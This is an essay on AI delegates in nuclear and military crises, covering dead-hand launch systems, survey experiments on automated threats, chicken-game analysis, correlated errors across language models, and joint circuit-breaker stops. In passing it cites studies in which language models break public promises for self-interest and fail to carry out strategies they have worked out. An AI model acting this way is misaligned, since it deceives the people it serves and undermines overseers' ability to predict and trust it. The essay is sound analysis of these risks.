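The opposite device is a machine that carries on where a person might stop. The nearest real example is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which was to pass on launch authority if its sensors detected the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear attack and it could not reach the leadership. According to *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), three officers deep in a bunker would then fire small command rockets that would fly across the country and launch all the remaining Soviet missiles.

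Perimeter was defensive and only partly automatic, since it kept people in the process. It gave an enemy much less reason to hope that killing the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack would prevent retaliation. CSIS warns that in a conventional war between nuclear powers, a state that blinds its rival's networks to gain an advantage might set off such a system.

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character explains that a doomsday machine is pointless if kept secret. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, and the Western public learned of it only after the Cold War. This secrecy made little sense if the aim was to frighten Washington, but Perimeter may still have been useful to Soviet leaders, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

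In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States develop its own dead hand, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, could leave a president too little time to respond. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, criticised the idea, largely because taking people out of the decision could lead to an accidental launch.

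Official policy has gone the other way. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop, and War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* reports that Britain and France joined it in a 2022 statement on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches. China has made some similar commitment, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

They are worried about a use of automation that Lowther and McGiffin did not propose. A state could invade a neighbour and announce that its computers will launch a nuclear weapon if anyone intervenes, protecting its conquest with the same technology that Perimeter used to guarantee retaliation. An ordinary nuclear threat would have little credibility here, because everyone knows that the leader would be reluctant to carry it out. This reluctance acts as an informal stop and weakens the threat just as a delegate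 that is known to stop does. An automatic launcher removes the reluctance, because it will launch whenever its programmed conditions occur, even if doing so would be suicidal, unless its designers have built in some restraint.

### How British voters and MPs responded

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this reasoning in three experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American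 intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real, and in the second they also confirm that the system is switched on.

The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, whether Britain should join in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO did not cross it.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
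| Participants | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (39.1% with, 38.5% without) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation |
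| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (28.2% with, 26.3% without) |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. The automated version was worded rather strongly, telling people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence for the second study. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

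The MPs' answers are the most relevant to real crises and the hardest to interpret. Each MP read both versions in random order. They thought a nuclear strike was equally likely in both, but they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, which they could not bargain with, and so been more careful to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters when the threat was unprecedented.

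Either explanation is plausible, but the result is also fragile. Nine points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was 0.18. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports how people reacted when Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control moved MPs' opinion by 0.39 on the same scale, about twice the further 0.18 that automation added.

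In the earlier version, people's belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on the first group's willingness to back down. Much of the effect came from something else, which fits the MPs' answers. The simple calculation, in which a rival responds only to the net risk it perceives, may therefore leave out much of what makes a machine frightening.

The answers also suggest that the 1% threshold in that calculation should not be taken literally. Between 42% and 47% of the first group supported crossing the line, even though many of them thought a nuclear strike would probably follow. The scenario threatened as little as one nuclear weapon, not total war, and Britain had a treaty obligation to help. Survey participants also don't have to live with the consequences.

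No participant in these experiments considered a delegate that might stop. If people treat machines consistently, learning that a delegate will halt escalation should make a threat less frightening, just as learning of an automatic launcher made it more frightening. But the public also expected automation to cause more accidents, and people who distrust machines may not believe that one would prevent war. A threat would then keep more of its force than the table above suggests. The MPs did not share the public's suspicion, so they might discount the threat more. A third version of the scenario, in which an AI system can call off a Russian launch, would test this directly.

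Schwartz and Horowitz also let their participants know for certain that the launcher was on, and they say the effect of doubt needs further research. A real government would have to persuade its rival. They suggest that it could demonstrate the system, stake its reputation on public statements, send private messages, or keep its claim vague and hope that the possibility is enough.

### The advantage of a stubborn agent

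An automatic launcher is an extreme case of strategic delegation, in which one party, the principal, changes how others behave by handing a decision to an agent whose aims differ from its own. Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, using car insurance as one example. A driver who threatens to sue over a minor accident may be bluffing, because a lawsuit costs more than it is worth. People believe an insurance company's threat because the company needs a reputation for following through in future cases. The driver therefore does better by letting the company handle the dispute.

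The same reasoning applies to a crisis. Suppose the risk of catastrophe rises gradually until one side quits. The leader would quit at 1% and the rival at 2%, so the leader would lose. But if the leader hands the decision to a delegate with instructions to hold out until 5%, and the rival knows this, the rival gives way at once because it can't outlast the delegate. The leader then wins with almost no danger.

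If the rival doesn't know about the stop, it holds on against the same delegate, expecting the leader to quit at 1%, and the risk climbs to 2% before the rival gives up. For a leader who values the prize at 20 units and catastrophe at minus 990, winning at a 2% risk is worth slightly less than yielding at the start. The stubborn instructions add danger without producing the early surrender that would have justified it. Dr. Strangelove makes the same complaint about a doomsday machine kept secret.

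Economists, including Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, developed a formal version for companies in the 1980s. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 120 minus the total number of units they sell, and production costs nothing. If both simply maximise profit, each sells 40 units at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. If one owner publicly promises its manager a bonus for every unit sold, large enough that the manager wants to sell 60, the other firm's best response is to cut back to 30. The price falls to 30, and the first owner earns 1,800 before paying the bonus. The owner gains by hiring a manager who cares more about sales than the owner does.

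The gain depends on the other firm seeing the contract. If the bonus is secret, the other firm still sells 40 units. The manager with the bonus sells 55, the price falls to 25, and the owner earns only 1,375, less than with an ordinary contract. In 1991 the economist Michael Katz showed that secret contracts often can't work as commitments, because the rival can't react to a contract it hasn't seen. The owner therefore does best to have the manager maximise profit, and the rival will expect that.

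AI delegates look well suited to this kind of commitment, since a government can write down exactly what they should do, but showing those instructions to a rival is harder. Rivals can study a general's reputation, which takes decades to form, whereas an update can change a program overnight. Even a rival who had read the code would need to know that the military was actually running it and that the leader had no private way to overrule it. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, people still have to design an automated launcher, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it. If a rival thinks the leader will override it at the last minute, the threat again depends on the leader's own willingness to carry it out.

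Leaders who want concessions gain by hiding a delegate that is more cautious than the rival expects and by advertising one that is more stubborn, so their public statements will tend to exaggerate how far their delegates would go. Leaders who mainly fear a war gain by revealing a stop, because a rival who knows about it has less reason to panic or strike first. The CSIS players who lacked information about the rival's AI wanted this kind of openness, and thought the crisis would be more stable if both sides understood what each had. But a rival will find it hard to tell which kind of leader is speaking, because a leader who plans to switch the stop off later can make the same announcement.

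## What happens when both leaders count on a stop

A rival who learns about one side's delegate will probably want one too, and each leader can then count on two delegates to stop. A leader may grow more confident by trusting their own delegate, trusting the rival's, or treating the two as a double safeguard. Each kind of trust removes restraint in a different way. The numbers in the worked examples are again illustrative.

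### Each leader trusts their own delegate

Suppose both leaders take a step in the same crisis, and either step could run out of control. Without delegates, each leader accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe, so the chance that at least one step ends in catastrophe is about 2%. Now suppose both acquire delegates that they expect to stop 90% of runaways. Each leader then takes a step with a 10% risk of running out of control, believing that the risk of catastrophe is still 1%. If both delegates stop only half of runaways, each step carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 9.75%. Over ten rounds, that chance rises to 64%, compared with 18% without delegates.

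Each leader thinks the danger is about 1% partly because each has counted only one of the two steps. Careful leaders could correct this by keeping their combined net risk at 1%. Each would then take a net risk of 0.5%, which means a raw risk of 5% with a trusted delegate. If the delegates catch only half of runaways, the joint chance of catastrophe is 4.9%, about half what it would be without the correction but still about five times what either leader believes.

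The bolder steps also send a false signal. A leader who sees the rival take a step with a raw risk of 10%, and doesn't know that the rival is counting on a delegate, will conclude that the rival will accept a 10% chance of nuclear war, when the true figure is 1%. The leader may give way, which is what the rival wants, but may also decide that the rival wants war and prepare for one. In Payne's tournament, high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it.

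### Each leader trusts the rival's delegate

A leader who trusts the rival's delegate has a reason to switch off their own. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models this kind of contest, in which only the delegates act while the leaders take the payoffs. Chicken is a natural example. Each leader secretly instructs a delegate either to stop at the brink or not to, and then receives one of these payoffs:

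| | Rival's delegate stops | Rival's delegate does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Own delegate stops** | 0 | −10 |
| **Own delegate does not stop** | 10 | −1,000 |

Let q be a leader's estimate of the chance that the rival's delegate will stop. The leader's expected payoff is −10 × (1 − q) from telling their own delegate to stop, and 10 × q − 1,000 × (1 − q) from telling it not to stop. The two are equal when q is 99%, so a leader who is more than 99% sure that the rival's delegate will stop expects to do better by telling their own not to. At 99.5%, for example, telling it not to stop looks worth about 5 units, and telling it to stop about zero. If both leaders are that sure and act on it, neither delegate stops and both leaders lose 1,000 units.

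When both leaders have correct beliefs, a collision is very unlikely. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random and neither can gain by changing its odds. Each delegate stops 99% of the time, so both fail to stop in 1 crisis out of 10,000. Mistaken confidence makes a collision much more likely. If each leader independently and wrongly removes the stop in 1 crisis out of 10, and keeps it otherwise, the delegates collide in 1 crisis out of 100.

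It takes a lot of evidence to be more than 99% sure of a delegate. A government would need about 300 clean trials in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The threshold also rises with the stakes. If a collision means a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the leader has to be 99.9% sure. So a careful leader would seldom have grounds to remove the stop. The worry is leaders whose confidence comes from reputation or sales material, or from the belief that a machine with a stop always uses it.

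People seem inclined to take advantage of a machine they expect to be considerate. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they returned its cooperation less often and exploited it more. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people who realise a robot will cooperate "no matter what" will use this for their own ends. These were laboratory games in which participants lost little by misjudging the machine, whereas a leader who misjudges it in the game above loses 1,000.

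Leaders can easily misjudge whether an AI delegate will stop. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten openly available language models play five classic games against each other, including chicken. In chicken, IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model refused to swerve in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger Granite model always swerved. A leader who had studied either of those two and then faced the 8-billion version would have confidently expected it to stop, and would almost always have been wrong. If two copies of the 8-billion version played each other and chose independently, both would refuse to swerve in about 92% of rounds.

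The sibling models that swerved also earned the best scores in chicken, and the stubborn model earned the worst, so caution worked well against a varied field. But these are small models playing an abstract game with no instructions from a leader, so we can learn more from the result about how unreliable it is to predict one model's behavior from its siblings' than about what a military system would do.

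A public promise to stop may not help either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier models in games of this type and reported in its subtitle that they "easily break public promises for self-interest".

Even leaders who wanted the mixed equilibrium would find it hard to carry out. A delegate would have to refuse to stop in exactly 1% of crises, chosen at random. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that language models can work out the right mixed strategy for a game and then fail to follow it. If both delegates aimed for 1% but refused 5% of the time, the collision rate would rise from 1 to 25 in 10,000. A random-number generator would fix this, but a head of government seems unlikely to approve one.

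Similar delegates might do better than the equilibrium. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses players who think there is some chance that the other will follow whatever strategy they choose. Refusing to stop then looks worse, because the other player may refuse too. With the payoffs above, a 50% chance of the other side following the same strategy cuts each side's rate of not stopping from 1% to about 0.3%, and two delegates that were certain they were identical would both stop. But this reasoning only applies to a delegate that is free to choose, not one whose leader has already told it not to stop.

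### Two delegates as a double safeguard

A leader can also keep their own stop and treat the rival's as a backup. Suppose that one stop is enough to end the danger and that each delegate fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both delegates fail in 1% of runaways, so the pair has a catch rate of 99%. Under the earlier formula, a leader who believes this and has a tolerable risk of 1% will accept a step that is certain to run out of control. But if the two delegates always fail on the same occasions, the pair is no better than one of them, and the real risk of that step is 10%.

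Whether one stop is enough depends on the crisis. One driver can prevent a crash by swerving, but two navies firing at each other may both have to stop. When both must stop, shared failures lower the risk instead of raising it. If each delegate fails 10% of the time, such a crisis goes unstopped 19% of the time when they fail independently and 10% of the time when they always fail together.

No one has measured how often two military AI delegates would fail together. Nearly all researchers who have measured this for language models on other tasks find that the models share far more errors than chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice.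 More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

The experiment closest in subject to a military delegate uses the Launch Interceptor Program, a NASA specification for software that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers implement it independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran a million test cases on 48 versions that had passed an initial screening. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases,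 against 115 expected under independence. Of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different coding agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Much of the overlap arose because many versions computed the circle passing through three points when they needed the smallest circle enclosing them, which can be smaller. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Rival delegates could likewise fail together without a common developer, because a confusing event, such as an aircraft off course or a jammed satellite, presents both with the same hard problem at the same moment.

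Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let three versions vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the trios never failed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit with programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed.

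Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.46 between models from different providers and 0.53 between models from the same one. (A correlation of 0 means no linear link between the errors, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions.) *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Leading judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as judges within Google's Gemini family. Pairing a leading model with an openly available one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

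The table shows what those correlations would mean for two delegates that each fail 10% of the time.

| Error correlation | Where researchers measured it | Chance that both delegates fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere; this is full independence | 1% |
| 0.07 | A leading judge and an openly available one (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 1.6% |
| 0.42 | Leading judges from different providers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 4.8% |
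| 0.53 | Models from the same provider (Chen) | 5.8% |
| 1 | Nowhere; this is identical failure | 10% |

For the leader who took a step that was certain to run out of control, the last column is the real chance of catastrophe.

Different models' errors are not always highly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although the correlation was about 0.90 for most of the other models it tested. Some of the high figures also overstate the problem of shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, including GPT-4o, on 568 questions. But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, so part of that figure reflects events that nobody could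 have predicted.

If both governments used the same model, their delegates would probably fail together much more often. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Rivals are unlikely to knowingly buy the same system, but they might build on the same openly available model or train different models on much the same strategic writing.

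Even if any single delegate can call a halt, adding delegates lowers the risk that they all miss a danger only up to a point. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 5.2% of them. The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%, so a government that tested its safeguards two at a time would underestimate how often they all fail. In the Colombian study, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If each had guessed wrong half the time, independently of the others, they would all have missed only about 0.003%. Giving every delegate the power to halt also increases false alarms. Two delegates that each flag 5% of harmless incidents could together stop nearly 10%.

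### Waiting for the other side to act

Even two delegates that work perfectly can fail to stop a crisis if each leaves it to the other. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone benefits if at least one player acts, but whoever acts loses something, so each player would rather someone else did it. In a crisis, the side that stops first might lose territory or be humiliated.

*Coopshift* (2026) gives language models a three-player version and notes that its equilibria without randomness have exactly one volunteer. The game doesn't determine which player that should be. If the players are interchangeable and can't communicate, the natural equilibrium is again a random one. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe is worth 1,000 to each side and that whoever stops loses 10. With two delegates, each holds back 1% of the time, and nobody stops in 1 crisis out of 10,000, as in chicken.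 With three, each holds back 10% of the time, and nobody stops in 1 out of 1,000. With five, nobody stops in about 1 out of 300. Extra delegates could come from allied governments, or from a single armed force that gives its ships, aircraft and cyber units one each.

That prediction may be too gloomy. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that each person is less likely to act as the group grows, but they typically don't find that the chance of anyone volunteering falls. The experiments had human players, though, and a program that follows the equilibrium literally might behave more as the theory predicts.

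Sharing a duty also makes it less clear who is to blame. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that when a decision involves two agents, responsibility is diffused unless one of them decides alone. Allies might accept that arrangement, but enemies will not let the other side's machine decide for both.

Scott Sagan found much the same problems with guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons why adding guards might make a site less secure: a single fault can defeat every guard at once (common-mode error), each guard may rely on the others (shirking), and people who feel better protected may take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking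 about how many guards will do the job*, replied that these problems are only a reason for planners to think carefully about the number, and that extra guards may still bring a substantial benefit. Likewise, if the leaders didn't change their behaviour, a second delegate would still help, even if it shared some of the first one's failures. Two delegates with an error correlation of 0.42 both fail 4.8% of the time, which is less than half the failure rate of one.

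### Would rational leaders see it coming?

A game theorist would object that the mutual mistakes above can't last. In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is its best response to what the other actually does. Two leaders are not in equilibrium if each expects the other's delegate to stop and has told their own not to. Each should notice that the rival can reason the same way, watch the rival's early moves and revise the instructions to their own delegate. Collisions would then be as rare as in the mixed equilibrium, at 1 in 10,000.

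This objection is strongest against leaders who trust the rival's delegate to stop, because they have reason to doubt that trust once they imagine the rival relying on their delegate in the same way. It is weaker against leaders who overrate their own delegate. Thinking harder about the rival does not correct a leader's mistaken estimate of their own software, and both governments could make that mistake for the same reason, such as flattering test results. A rational leader would also ask whether the two delegates might fail together, but could not find out without access to the rival's system.

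Rationality alone doesn't give leaders correct beliefs about their rivals. Besides its mixed equilibrium, the game of chicken has two others, in which one side stops and the other does not. Each leader can rationally expect to be the one who holds firm, and if both act on that expectation, both remove their stops.

The remaining option is learning, which works best in a slow crisis where each side can see what the other's delegate does. Suppose a leader is 99.5% sure that the rival's delegate is the kind that will stop at the brink. That kind halts 95% of early incidents, while a stubborn one halts only 20%. If the rival's delegate then fails to halt one early incident, the leader's confidence falls to about 93%. That is below the 99% threshold, so the leader does best to restore the stop.

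Good news about the rival's delegate is more dangerous because it can persuade a more cautious leader to remove the stop. A leader who starts out 98% sure that the rival's delegate will stop keeps the stop in their own delegate's instructions. If the rival's delegate then halts one early incident, the leader's confidence rises to 99.6%, and removing the stop looks worthwhile. Two leaders who watch each other's delegates halt a minor clash may both remove the stop before a serious one, each wrongly assuming that the other's delegate still has its old instructions.

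The order in which leaders revise their instructions also matters. Suppose both discover that neither delegate will stop. If they revise at the same moment, both delegates will stop, each leader will see that changing back would bring an easy win, and both may do so. If one leader revises first and the other can see it, the danger ends, because one delegate will now stop and neither leader gains by changing again. But this outcome favors the leader who didn't revise, so each has a reason to wait for the other, and an even better reason to announce early that their delegate won't stop and make that instruction hard to change.

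All of this requires that each leader can see or infer the rival delegate's instructions. If those instructions are secret, a leader can judge them only by the rival's behaviour, and a delegate that halts small incidents may have different orders for large ones. Announcements are weak evidence because leaders have reasons to exaggerate.

Leaders may also be slow to revise their strategy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people programmed agents to play for them in games where a group has to reach a shared target. Delegation seemed to work as a commitment. Even people who were allowed to reprogram their agents kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less than people who played for themselves. This helps a group working towards a common goal, but in chicken, a leader who does not respond to a bad first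 round ignores the only warning available.

Speed removes any chance to learn. *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares military AI with the trading algorithms behind the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when by its account the Dow Jones index fell more than 9% in five minutes. Algorithms reacting to each other drove the fall, and investors who stepped in made it worse by selling. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no authority can halt two armies in the same way. The comparison is loose, since a share price can recover the same afternoon, but it shows how a chain of individually sensible reactions can finish before anyone has revised an instruction.

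Leaders would also lack practice. Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 repetitions of a game to tell the models apart reliably. They also tested programs that learn over 300 rounds which model to send against an unknown opponent. The best of these simply tried each option and shifted towards those that did well. It beat the other learning programs in every game but did worse than using the best single model throughout. Versions designed for an opponent that changes its behaviour did no better. Two governments will never face each other in 150 comparable crises, and each would be changing its software between crises.

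Without practice, both sides could be confident at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power, and two of them might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. The paper is mainly about AI far more capable than today's, but a delegate's catch rate is just as hard to measure from outside. The superpowers spent decades working out procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and Rendall and colleagues note that nothing comparable yet exists for a crisis involving AI more advanced than people.

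## Arrangements that could make a stop hold on both sides

In the game of chicken above, a leader who is sure that the rival's delegate will stop can win 10 units by telling their own delegate not to stop, and the rival loses 10. So if only one government installs a reliable stop in its delegate and proves it, the rival can win easily.

A joint stop, which takes effect on both sides or on neither, removes this temptation because one side can no longer hold firm while the other gives way. Either both stop and get 0, or neither stops and both lose 1,000. A leader who pulls out of the joint stop also releases the rival, so pulling out wins nothing by itself.

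The hard part is getting leaders to join. If both judge each other correctly, each loses only 0.1 units on average in the ordinary game because collisions are rare, so a joint stop saves them very little. A leader who is 99.5% sure that the rival will stop expects to gain about 5 units by staying out. Overconfident leaders are the most likely to collide and see the least reason to join.

No authority can impose a joint stop on two governments, so they would have to build one from separate promises. One way is for each side's forces to pause for a few minutes, and to stay paused only while the other side's do. Suppose that during such a pause a cheater gains 0.5 units and the victim loses 0.5, instead of 10 each. Cheating would then look worthwhile only to a leader who was more than 99.95% sure that the rival would stop, up from 99%.

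A joint stop mainly makes the two sides' failures more likely to happen together, because both halts depend on the same trigger. As with the two navies, that helps when both sides have to stop and hurts when one side stopping would be enough. Governments could keep their own delegates as a backup. If the joint stop fails 10% of the time, and two independent delegates that must both act fail to end the crisis 19% of the time, the whole arrangement fails in 1.9% of runaways.

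### Circuit breakers in stock markets

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading on all of them. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger these, because that late in the afternoon only a 20% fall in the Dow would have halted trading. An automatic five-second pause in the main stock-index future on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did help, and the future's price began to recover. The pause did not cover the many individual shares that traded on other exchanges, and some of those kept falling, a few of them to a penny.

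Regulators responded with halts for single stocks and later tightened the market-wide rules. China introduced its own market-wide breaker in January 2016.

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US single stocks, from June 2010 | A 10% move within five minutes | Five-minute pause |
| US single stocks, since 2013 | The price sits for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average (5% either side for most large stocks) | Five-minute pause |
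| US whole market, since 2013 | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | 15-minute halt at the first two levels, closure for the day at the third |
| China, January 2016 | The CSI 300 index moves 5% or 7% in a day | 15-minute halt at the first level, closure for the day at the second |

The Chinese breaker tripped on its first trading day, 4 January. The market reopened after the 15-minute halt and fell to the 7% line within minutes. On 7 January the same thing happened so quickly that trading ended for the day within half an hour, and that evening the regulator suspended the rule. Its spokesman partly blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a halt coming rush to sell before it locks them in.

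In 1994 Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a model that traders who fear a halt will trade sooner, which can make the halt more likely. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found signs of such a rush on 27 October 1997, when the Dow reopened after one halt and within about 25 minutes fell far enough to trigger a second.

But David Abad and Roberto Pascual found that Spanish share prices did not speed up as they neared their limits, perhaps because reaching a limit there started a short auction, so nobody was locked in. An industry group that reviewed the four American market-wide halts of March 2020 also found little sign of a magnet effect. China's breaker had two unusually close thresholds, and it took effect in a week when factory data was weak, the currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. The magnet effect seems to depend on the design of the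 halt, and the Chinese episode can't show how much of the selling the effect caused.

### What carries over to a crisis between states

The rush probably carries over, because something like it has happened in war. Before the Vietnam ceasefire of 28 January 1973, both sides' troops raced to seize villages and raise their flags over them, since each side expected to keep whatever it held when the fighting stopped. A joint stop that froze forces in place would reward a similar rush, just when the crisis was close to getting out of control.

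Governments could weaken the incentive to seize ground before a stop by requiring forces to return to their pre-crisis positions. Exchanges did something similar after the flash crash, when they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from pre-crash levels. Reversing a military advance is harder than cancelling a trade because troops have to physically leave the territory they captured, and a delegate that can order a halt may have no way to make them withdraw.

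Two governments could also hide the exact stopping point by having a computer draw it at random from an agreed range and seal it, so that neither could time a last push. Each escalation within that range would then carry some risk of triggering the halt, much like a step down Schelling's slope. But cheating would be harder to detect, because neither side could say in advance when the other ought to stop.

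Many other features of markets have no military equivalent, including an exchange's authority over everyone who trades on it. In place of that authority, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would require every military AI system to include a circuit breaker triggered by a common "escalation metric". The metric might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too fast, offensive action would pause or scale back, but surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

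Everyone sees the same share price at once, but each side in a border clash has to estimate the number of combatants and has reasons to misreport it. The proposal's closest precedent, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, checks stockpiles and factories over months, while a circuit breaker would need agreed figures within minutes. The Center concedes that an aggressor could advance while staying under the trigger, and that a defender might suffer short-term defeats. It accepts these risks to prevent a wider war, but a government about to lose territory might not.

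Regulators can also learn from failure. China withdrew a bad rule after four days, and American regulators have rewritten theirs several times. Two nuclear powers could test a joint stop in simulations, but if it failed in a real crisis, they might not get a chance to fix it.

### Who would refuse a joint stop

A strong objection to a joint stop is that a government that relies on nuclear danger for leverage gives up that leverage by accepting one, so for some states refusing is the sensible choice. During the Cold War, NATO refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first because it counted on the danger of nuclear war to offset the larger Soviet armies.

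Suppose a state with a small army would lose 100 units in an invasion and 990 in a nuclear catastrophe. A joint stop that covers only nuclear escalation would leave it with a 50% chance of invasion, an expected loss of 50. Without the stop, the nuclear danger cuts the chance of invasion to 10% but carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, for an expected loss of about 15. The state would therefore refuse the stop.

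Widening the scope of the stop can reverse this. If it also halts tanks at the border in nine invasions out of ten, the expected loss with the stop falls to about 5 and the state would sign. But its stronger neighbour then has a reason to refuse, because the stop removes the advantage of the neighbour's army. Each version of the arrangement requires one side to give something up, and that side would want a concession elsewhere.

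Governments also suspend such arrangements to protest each other's conduct. Xiaodon Liang reports in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that China did not follow up its November 2023 arms control talks with the United States because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. If either side can suspend a joint stop in protest, it may be suspended just before the two governments need it.

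### Checking the rival's instructions

If governments can't agree on a joint stop, they could still show each other their delegates' orders. Verifying those orders brings each side's estimate of the rival delegate's catch rate closer to the actual rate, but it doesn't improve the delegate.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that making an adversary somewhat more confident of this might be enough to avert a preventive war. In a game of chicken, however, reassurance can increase the danger, because a leader who becomes sure enough that the rival's delegate will stop has a reason to remove their own delegate's stop. Inspections would therefore have to cover both delegates at the same time and continue for as long as either is in service.

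The simplest technique is for each government to give the other a digital fingerprint of its AI delegate's instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If either government later reveals its instructions, its rival can check that they match the fingerprint. A match shows that the text existed when the fingerprint was shared, but not that the armed forces are using it.

Patell and Guest distinguish "tying hands", which increases the later penalty for breaking a promise, from "foreclosure", which makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. A published stopping rule ties hands. They doubt that this is enough when the gain from breaking a promise is very large, as the gain from winning a nuclear crisis might be. Foreclosure would be something like a lock that opens only with both governments' codes, and it is hard to imagine a government giving its enemy a veto over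 its own weapons.

A signal that would be believable from a government with fixed aims may also fail if new officials could take over, or if the present ones could change their minds once they had the advantage. An AI delegate's intentions might change with a single software update in the middle of a crisis.

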